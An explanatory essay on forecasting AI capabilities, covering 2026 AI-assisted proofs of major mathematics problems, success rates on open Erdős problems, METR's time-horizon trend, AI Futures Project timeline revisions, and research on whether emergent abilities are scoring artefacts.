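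On October 26 OpenAI also released a computer-checked proof of half of the Yang–Mills problem. The proof established that the quantum theory describing the carriers of the strong nuclear force is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five outside experts, including Douglas and Gross, accepted it in November, but found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. The Metaculus date of May 2052 was for both halves, so it could still be right.

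### The Riemann hypothesis

Anthropic had tried and failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis in the summer. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 10, 2026) says that Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Claude generated 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and over a day and a half Claude coordinated about 60 copies of itself while he mostly sent encouragement.

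Claude raised the known minimum share of zeros on the centre line from 41.6% to 67.2%, but it didn't prove the Riemann hypothesis. It had rated its chances of achieving anything as low, possibly because it was trained on text about how hard open problems are. Anthropic wrote that it didn't expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof.

Extrapolating this measure wouldn't have given a date for the proof. Mathematicians had raised the share gradually over decades, and Claude added more than 25 points at once. A proof needed another idea, because the share is a long-run proportion, and even 100% would have allowed rare exceptions.

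On November 20, fourteen weeks after Anthropic reported the failure, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he and Claude had found together. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints much of his account. Alpöge's timeline begins on October 6 with an argument in OpenAI's release and ends on November 16, so the decisive work took about six weeks. He combined two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the right analogy, after which, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him.

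Someone forecasting in September would have had to guess that OpenAI was about to publish that argument and that a mathematician at a rival company would see how to use it. Even the people closest to the work couldn't have known both things in August.

The proof is a library of 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day after four checks:

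1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's standard library.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and got the same result.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several independently written programs checked every step of the proof itself.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that all 175,187 modules of the library compiled and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. One of the independent programs checked the full proof in less than half an hour. Claude's written explanation runs to more than 250,000 pages, which a team of referees would have needed years to check.

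Metaculus forecasters had been moving their date for the Riemann hypothesis earlier, but too slowly. According to Mowshowitz, it was 2059 in November 2025, in the 2040s in July 2026 and about 2035 just before the announcement. He points out that many participants don't update their forecasts regularly, so the true expectation by then was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but still much later than 2026. Professional mathematicians were surprised too. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) calls the announcement a huge surprise even after everything AI had done that year.

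Claude did no better when someone asked it for the probability of a proof within a 40-day window. It answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Even the Metaculus date implied about 0.8% for any 40 days, assuming a constant rate that gives a 50% chance of a proof within nine years. Claude later concluded that its biggest error had been failing to treat the question as evidence, because people seldom ask about such a short period unless something may have happened.

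On Kalshi, a real-money prediction market, the probability that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within about a week of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz thinks that 5% had been too low and that the rise was an overreaction. The proof was a good reason to expect faster progress in general, but it provided little evidence about whether the same methods would work on P versus NP.

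### Problems that the systems failed to solve

To estimate how likely the next attempt is to succeed, a forecaster needs developers to disclose their failures as well as their successes. Four exercises in 2026 make an estimate possible. In the table, "settled" means that a system proved or disproved the statement, except that for OpenAI's 372 problems it also covers partial solutions.

| Exercise | Problems tried | Settled | Share |
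|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind on Erdős problems, January | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Google DeepMind on formalised Erdős statements, May | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| OpenAI's internal model, October | About 4,000 | 372 | 9% |

The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports about 4,000 attempts for the October release. If only full solutions count, OpenAI's share falls from 9% to about 6%. The average result used roughly three hours of computing on an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscription, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. The proof about the zeta function was an exception and presumably took far more.

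The rows don't show a clean trend, because the problems differed as much as the systems did. The May figure also depends on what is counted, since the nine statements belong to seven problems, and the system settled only four of those beyond dispute. For the other three, it had solved a part or a variant of the problem, or the answer depended on what "density" meant.

*FrontierMath Erdős* is the most carefully controlled of the four. Adamczewski and Bloom designed it to avoid the gaps in company announcements that Tao had criticised. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and seemed the hardest and most interesting. Each had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it. Every model worked alone, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per conjecture, and had to produce a proof or disproof that Lean accepted.

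A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 problems. Four other models, including the one that had helped refute the Jacobian conjecture, settled none. Each attempt cost $300, so each solution cost about $10,000 including failed attempts.

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, often with a larger budget. It settled three more conjectures, including one from 1931 that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts, but two others in only one attempt out of three, so a single failure is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. Astra produced nothing in 172 completed attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures.

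The 3% probably underestimates Astra's mathematical ability. A model may find a correct argument but reach its spending limit while translating it into Lean, especially if Lean's library lacks the results it needs. The figure is also imprecise. Two successes in 68 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.4% to 10%, so they don't show that Astra was worse than the model behind the October results.

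AI can transform a subject even if it fails on most problems. With a success rate of 6% or 9%, a system that can try 4,000 problems in a few weeks will settle hundreds, and it can retry the rest when a better model is available. Forecasters who asked whether AI could solve a typical open problem would have answered no throughout 2026 and missed how many problems it was settling.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, approached the matter from the problems instead of the attempts. Of the 100 open problems that mathematical papers mention most often, 32 fell in the six months to early December. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. Fewer than 32 solutions in 34 years is less than one a year, so a forecaster using this base rate would have expected at most one in the same six months.

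The 32 solutions came from a few companies' models within half a year, so they are not 32 separate forecasting failures. djbinder also found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI was not just disproving conjectures.

All these figures cover problems that people chose. Buzzard told Roytburg in July that machines were "abysmal" at asking their own questions, because everything they asked was boring, obviously true or obviously false. Adamczewski and Bloom also note that their benchmark leaves out finding good problems, which is the harder part for many mathematicians.

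### Why the forecast questions are still open

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has not settled the LEAP question. Under the rules Mayland described, a qualifying outlet has to publish the proof, and Alpöge has released only the Lean library and a short letter. If a journal publishes a readable version in 2027, the Clay Institute could recognise it in 2029 at the earliest. The answer can be yes by the end of 2030 only if an outlet publishes the proof by the end of 2028. If recognition takes seven years, as it did for the Poincaré conjecture, the answer will be no.

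The forecasters' scores will depend on this paperwork.

| Forecast | Brier score if the answer is yes | Brier score if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' median for 2030 (20.4%) | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Mayland for 2030 (40%) | 0.36 | 0.16 |

The outcome for 2027 will almost certainly be no. Mayland's 2% would then score 0.0004, close to perfect, although AI had done the mathematics by 2026. A forecaster who correctly predicted that AI would help prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2027, but gave the question 90% without reading the rules, would score 0.81. Mayland deserves credit for answering the question as written, but his score isn't evidence that he foresaw how fast AI would improve. Nor does the 0.81 show that the other forecaster was wrong about AI.

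The Metaculus question about an independent AI requires that the AI worked independently and that a peer-reviewed journal published the proof. Alpöge chose the direction of the research and steered Claude towards the key analogy, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis probably won't count even after publication. LEAP's question allows human collaboration, so the proof could still count for that one.

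A two-year wait gives mathematicians time to find mistakes, and before 2026 a proof of this size would have needed it. Computer checking has removed most of the doubt about correctness, but the rules for resolving forecasting questions haven't changed. A platform's median date may include several years of waiting that have nothing to do with AI. Readers who want to know when AI will be able to do something have to subtract those years, but forecasters seldom say how many they added.

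### A LEAP question whose answers were not probabilities

Another LEAP question caused confusion about what its numbers meant. The institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it does years of research in days or weeks and independently develops new cures for cancer. The average expert gave 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress, and the institute first reported these figures as probabilities.

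But the panel had been asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened, so its answers weren't probabilities. Critics pointed out in November 2025 that this is like predicting a candidate's share of the vote. A candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote might have an 80% or greater chance of winning.

Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 51% chance of progress so rapid that everyone will choose the rapid scenario, and a 49% chance of almost no progress, in which case nobody will. The expected share for the rapid scenario is 51%, but the median share is 100%, and the panelist could sensibly give either answer. A second panelist who is certain that 51% will choose the rapid scenario in 2030 would also answer 51%, despite having a very different view of the future.

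The institute asked in this way because nobody can measure directly which scenario comes closest to reality, and a vote at least gives a definite result for scoring the forecasts. By December 2025 it had corrected its report to describe the figures as expected shares of the panel.

The vote may still be hard to predict, because in 2030 the panelists will have to choose a single scenario even if mathematics has gone far beyond the rapid one and household robots are behind the slow one. In the slow scenario, AI systems rarely produce new solutions to difficult problems, which was already untrue of mathematics by the autumn of 2026. The same scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes.

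## Extending trend lines

Forecasters had almost no trend to extrapolate for the Millennium problems. Many forecasts of when AI will automate research now start from a trend, as Yamashita's and Bostrom's forecasts for Go did.

The method has three steps:

1. Choose a measure of progress, such as a benchmark score.
2. Fit a curve to its past values.
3. Name the level that stands for the target ability, and read off the date when the curve gets there.

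The measure may not follow the ability that people care about. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that the model set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's index of mathematics benchmarks but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on Epoch's software index. A trend line for one index gives little information about the other. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more basic objection that AI ability has no unit like the degree Celsius, which represents the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale. Without such a unit, a straight line on a chart needn't mean steady progress.

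Choosing a curve adds another error, because several curves can fit the past data but give different forecasts. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so tiny changes in the data can greatly change the estimate of where it will level off. Trend lines also tend to cover short periods because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, scores on leading benchmarks often reach the maximum within two years of release.

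The hardest part of forecasting AI research from a trend line is setting the target level, the score at which a system could do original work. Past scores can show how fast the line is rising, but not how high that level is.

### Scaling laws

The most reliable lines in AI are scaling laws, which relate a language model's average prediction error to the resources used in training. A common form is

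L(C) = E + aC^(−b)

L is the model's average error when it predicts the next fragment of text, and C is the amount of computation used to train it. E is the error that would remain no matter how large C became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The positive constants a and b come from fitting the formula to smaller models. A larger a means more error above E, and a larger b means that this error shrinks faster as C grows.

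If b is 0.05, for example, ten times as much computation removes about 11% of the error above the floor. Halving that error takes 2^(1/0.05), or about a million, times as much computation.

The formula is good at forecasting the error of a model that nobody has trained yet, as long as the training method stays the same. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computation.

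But the formula contains no dates. To get one, a forecaster also has to predict how much computation companies will buy, and allow for better training methods that change the constants. The formula also doesn't predict what a model will be able to do, and the relationship between prediction error and success at a task is much less regular.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure closer to useful work, called the "time horizon". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced it. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a person.

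As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled professionals first attempt each task, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes its length. The AI system then attempts each task six times. Most tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. METR fits the curve

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people a time t. A higher α means a stronger model, and a higher β means that success falls off more sharply as tasks get longer. Setting p to one half gives a 50% horizon of 2^(α/β). The 80% horizon is shorter, because the model has to be more reliable.

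The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI system works on them. Systems usually finish several times faster than people. The horizon is also an average over uneven results. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

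From 2019 to 2025 the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. Growth then sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, October 2026) gives 129 days for the whole period since 2023, which is a little over four months, or about sevenfold growth a year.

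The doubling time of METR's time horizons is better established than their lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data allowing for errors in the human task times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time stays the same if every horizon is too high by the same factor, but an error that grew with task length would change it.

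The human times are least certain for long tasks. METR (2026) measured times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the others. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Equal steps on the chart also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) allow for a curved relation between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for AI. They found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI systems. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth so far, but they see no reason to expect the same relation to hold for tasks longer than the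 present maximum of about 30 hours.

### From a 3-hour horizon to a 160-hour task

Suppose a model has a horizon of three hours in May 2026, and a forecaster decides that original research requires 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. If the horizon doubles every d months, the wait is

months = d × log₂(target ÷ starting horizon)

The horizon has to double log₂(160/3), or about 5.7, times. A target of 1,600 hours, about ten months of work, needs another 3.3 doublings.

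| Target | Doublings needed | If doubling takes 4 months | If doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours | 5.7 | 23 months (April 2028) | 40 months (September 2029) |
| 1,600 hours | 9.1 | 36 months (May 2029) | 63 months (August 2031) |

The earliest and latest dates are about 40 months apart. Raising the target adds 13 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower one, or 18 on average. Slowing the rate adds 17 months for the smaller target and 27 for the larger one, or 22 on average. The target therefore accounts for about 45% of the spread and the rate for 55%.

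More measurements can reduce the uncertainty about the slope, but not about how many hours research needs, and that estimate could plausibly be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Someone who thought research needed 16,000 hours would have to add another 13 to 23 months to the forecast.

The required success rate matters almost as much. In April 2026 the longest 80% horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours, while Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. An eightfold difference is three doublings, so requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the forecast date by 12 to 21 months.

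### How forecasts of the horizon turned out

Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the LEAP panel predicted the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. This exceeded the public's median and was within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

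The experts' answer was close to the old trend, a doubling every seven months, which goes from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of December. The recent trend, a doubling every four months, gives 6.4 hours. The panel would have been more accurate on this question if it had extended the recent trend.

The experts were even more cautious about the longer term. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, which implies that each doubling would take at least 18 months. The superforecasters' median was 2028 and the public's was 2037. The experts' and the public's dates are hard to reconcile with any doubling time METR has measured, unless the panelists expected progress to slow sharply.

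In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast that followed the trend more closely but still looked too low within weeks. In January the best 50% horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because progress might have sped up, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Opus 4.6 was soon measured at about 12 hours, although the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A four-month doubling time would have given roughly 37 hours for December. It may never be possible to check the forecast with METR's original tasks, because nearly all of Cotra's range lies above the 16-hour limit.

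Trend forecasts have been further off on a related measure, the horizon of models that must answer without writing out their reasoning. Researchers who fitted a trend to data up to April 2026 expected this horizon to pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes already. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all of the test problems, but even its lower bound of eight minutes exceeds the forecast for 2028.

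All these forecasts were made shortly before fast progress, so they don't show that extending a trend line always gives dates that are too late. In 2025, extending the trend line was more accurate than a plausible argument for a jump. Greenblatt had seen fairly strong reasons to expect very fast progress that year, perhaps including a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours, which was above the old trend but far below eight hours.

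### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has gone furthest in using trend lines to predict a date for automated research. Its main early milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. In its original model, the group measured progress by METR's horizon and chose the horizon that would mark this milestone.

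Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of its forecasters, moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier in April 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Part of the change came from lower estimates of the current doubling time, which fell from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland after METR revised its tasks and new models stayed on the faster trend. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years of work to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, though no measurement had shown that one year was the right level. With steady doubling, reaching the lower horizon takes 1.6 fewer doublings, which accounts for six to nine months of a change of about a year and a half.

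By August the group had lost some confidence in its measure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said it was unclear which horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon did. People also disagreed about how much the trend would accelerate, and the amount of acceleration could change the dates vastly. The group therefore added two other measures, company revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

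To apply the uplift method, Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2 and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20, and assumed that uplift minus one doubles every five months. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. That is about 21 months, which puts the milestone in May 2028. The target uplift is easier to interpret than a horizon because it comes from the definition of the milestone. The current uplift is harder to measure because much of the evidence consists of employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them.

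The next revision came less than three months later. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. The probability of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's August model, the most aggressive in the group.

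All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave such AI only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

The group published its reasons each time, but a low probability followed by such a quick revision suggests that the August range was too narrow. The November evidence is also an estimate of a rate, and a rate at the lower end of METR's range would have been much less surprising. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because METR heavily redacted the published assessment.

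### A benchmark with no trend to extend

Forecasters had no trend to extrapolate for ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark places an AI system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading models scored under 1%.

In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified the 100% score.

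A line fitted to the scores in March would have stayed near zero for years. A better curve would not have helped, because scores that close to zero contain hardly any information about when they will start to rise. Only the early history of other benchmarks, such as MATH, would have offered any guidance.

Whether a forecast comes true also depends on how the model is set up for the test. The same model gained almost 30 points from a different setup, so a forecast of "90% by the end of 2026" would be right under one set of rules, but this model would not yet have met it under the other.

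### Where original research falls on the line

Trend lines have a fairly good record against unaided judgement. In the 2022 tournament, simple rules beat individual forecasters, and a line through Go ratings would have ruled out most of the guesses made at the Turing centenary. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling METR's measure the best benchmark available "for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Critics of the graph still need to offer something better, and most alternatives have been opinions.

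These successes were all on measures with a known target. A Go program, for example, had to reach the rating of the best human players. Nobody knows what point on any measured trend line AI would have to reach to start producing original research.

METR's scale can't show the point at which AI will do original research, because it defines a task's length by how long people take to complete it. An open problem has no completion time until somebody solves it. A forecaster can't add up the hours of everyone who tried, either. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because they are separate pieces of work, and failed attempts at a conjecture may be just as separate.

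If the target is a guess, the forecast can be wrong even when every doubling arrives on schedule. Someone who equated original research with an 80% horizon of 160 hours would have expected it in April 2028 at the earliest, by the calculation above. OpenAI's model refuted Erdős's unit-distance conjecture about two years earlier, in May 2026, when the longest 80% horizon on METR's chart was about three hours. The comparison is loose, because METR's tasks are mostly about software and it hadn't measured that internal model.

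An 80% success rate was also the wrong requirement, since OpenAI's October results came from full or partial success on only about 9% of the problems tried. On METR's curve, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours would still have a 9% chance of completing tasks of nearly 400 hours. This extends the curve far beyond any task METR has used, but it shows how a model that looks unready by its 80% horizon might already produce discoveries.

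The trend line may instead be too optimistic for ordinary research work, which has to be reliable. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and couldn't find an upper limit to the model's ability. But on a separate open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR judged that it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

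METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. One task was to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Exponential growth continued on some tasks, but models were weaker where the work required judgement. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) similarly found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, even though two of them led Epoch's general index.

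Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap by comparing data on tasks inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons that he inferred from Epoch AI's general index. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as those on Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than expected from the trend.

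Naam's ratios are uncertain because the inferred horizons go beyond what METR can measure, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings. If that difference held steady, a forecast based on METR's trend line would be too early for real work by 20 months if horizons double every four months, or by 35 months if they double every seven. The same line was too late for the first important mathematical results.

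## Experiments on abilities that appear as models grow

When scores on a test are still near zero, as they were on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, forecasters have no trend to extend. Since 2022, researchers have compared language models of different sizes to find out whether there is another way to predict when a stronger model will succeed.

### The claim that some abilities appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On a chart of score against model size, the score stays near random guessing up to a certain size and then rises well above it. They concluded that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models. Developers don't aim for these abilities either. Wei points out in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that developers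 train the model only to predict the next word.

The examples came from earlier experiments. In most of them, the prompt contained a few solved questions, and the model had to answer a new one without further training. The table gives the scale at which some of the abilities appeared, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and in arithmetic operations used for training.

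| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering exam questions (30 topics from MMLU) | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Answering questions truthfully (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
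| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The model size at which an ability appears depends on training as well as on the task. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but took about the same amount of computation to train, and Wei and colleagues expected better training data to make abilities appear in smaller models.

The last row shows that a flat score can mislead experts. GPT-3 did no better than chance at comparing word meanings, even at its largest size. Its developers suspected the network's design or training was at fault and suggested a different design. Google then trained PaLM with the same general design as GPT-3, and the score rose well above chance between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters. Dozens of other tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, were still beyond every model in 2022, and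 researchers could not tell from the flat scores whether the next model would manage a task or no model ever would.

### Whether the scoring creates the jumps

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Arithmetic tests usually give no credit for an answer with four correct digits out of five. A model can therefore get steadily better at each digit while its score stays near zero.

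Suppose that an answer takes L steps and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the whole answer is right is p^L. For an answer of 100 steps:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

The chance of an error at each step falls steadily, by a factor of ten from each row to the next. But someone who looks only at whole answers sees a model that can't do the task, then one that sometimes can, then one that nearly always can.

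Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four models in the GPT-3 family, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. When only exact answers counted, scores on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models grew. When the researchers rescored the same answers by the number of changes needed to correct them, the improvement was gradual. They also wrote more test questions, and with enough of them even the smallest model got some answers exactly right, so its apparent score of zero was partly due to the test being too short.

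Similarly, two all-or-nothing scoring rules, one for multiple-choice questions and one for exact text, accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified in BIG-Bench. Google's LaMDA models showed sudden jumps on some multiple-choice tasks, but the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which scores the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers. BIG-Bench also has about 88,000 combinations of task, scoring rule and model family, so a few would probably show sudden jumps by chance.

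The researchers then produced jumps in computer vision, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. They trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the pictures rebuilt with an error below a chosen cut-off, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters also improved gradually on single characters, but showed a jump when they had to classify several in a row correctly.

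These tests show that a scoring rule can produce a jump, but not that every jump has this cause. Schaeffer and colleagues accept this and conclude only that some reported abilities appear to be mirages.

Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation a year earlier. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that larger models gave more probability to the correct answer even while their scores stayed near chance. But the researchers couldn't use this improvement to predict the size at which scores would start to rise. They also noted that scores jump even on tasks where the model only has to pick an answer, so a long chain of steps can't be the whole explanation.

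### Why steady progress can still be hard to date

If the mirage argument is right about a task, progress on it is smooth, but that helps a forecaster less than it seems to. Suppose a model starts with a 10% chance of an error at each of 100 steps, and this chance halves every year.

| Years from the start | Chance of an error at each step | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
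| 0 | 10% | 0.003% |
| 1 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 8% |
| 3 | 1.25% | 28% |
| 4 | 0.63% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.31% | 73% |

On a test of 200 such problems, the first model will almost certainly score zero. The next year's model has half the error rate but still has about a 30% chance of scoring zero. A forecaster who sees only the final scores could easily conclude after that year that the models aren't improving, three years before one solves half of the problems.

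A forecaster who measures the individual steps can do better, but needs to know how many steps the task takes. If the task takes 1,000 steps instead of 100, the model reaches a 50% success rate 3.3 years later. Anyone can count the digits in an addition problem, but until somebody has found the proof for an open problem, nobody knows how long it will be or what should count as a step, and nobody can mark the steps as right or wrong.

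As with METR's time horizons, the date also depends on the required success rate. This model reaches 8% after two years and 90% after about six and a half.

Replacing the all-or-nothing score with a smoother one doesn't avoid this difficulty, because people often care about the all-or-nothing score, as they do with a proof.

### What the independence assumption leaves out

The formula p^L assumes that errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this isn't true, but defend the assumption as an approximation that reproduces the shape of the published jumps. It works fairly well for digits in a sum, but research differs from addition in ways that greatly affect the result.

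Errors tend to occur together. Take two models that each get 90% of steps right on problems of 100 steps. The first makes its errors at random, so it solves 0.003% of the problems. The second gets every step right on nine problems out of ten and every step wrong on the tenth, so it solves 90%. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses mathematics to reach a related conclusion, that the speed at which errors build up in a long answer depends on how strongly its parts are correlated.

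Some steps are also much harder than others. A proof may consist of 99 routine steps and one that needs a new idea. A model that always gets the routine steps right but never has the idea gets 99% of the steps right. The formula gives it a 37% chance of finding the proof, but its real chance is zero. In this case, better accuracy on routine steps doesn't help predict when the first proof will come.

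Reports of errors building up can be hard to interpret for the same reasons. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on reasoning problems in Korean. Scores stayed near zero up to about 2 × 10²⁵ training operations and then rose suddenly. The last step in one group of problems was simple division, which models can usually do, so the study suggests that errors in earlier steps made the final answers wrong. This is plausible, but the models on either side of the jump came from different developers, so they differed in more than the amount of computation.

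### Jumps that remain under smoother scoring

Later experiments found jumps that remained when the scoring changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models over the course of their training, using two collections of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. It used three scores: the share of correct answers, the probability given to the correct answer, and the Brier score. All three stayed flat until the model's average error in predicting text fell below a certain level, then improved. The Brier score had removed the jumps in LaMDA, so whether a smoother score removes them seems to depend on the task and the models.

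Chance in training also causes jumps. A network starts training with random numbers, and different starting numbers can lead to different results. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from hundreds of random starts to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that had not, with few in between. The two groups remained when the researchers scored the models on a continuous measure of error instead of on exact answers.

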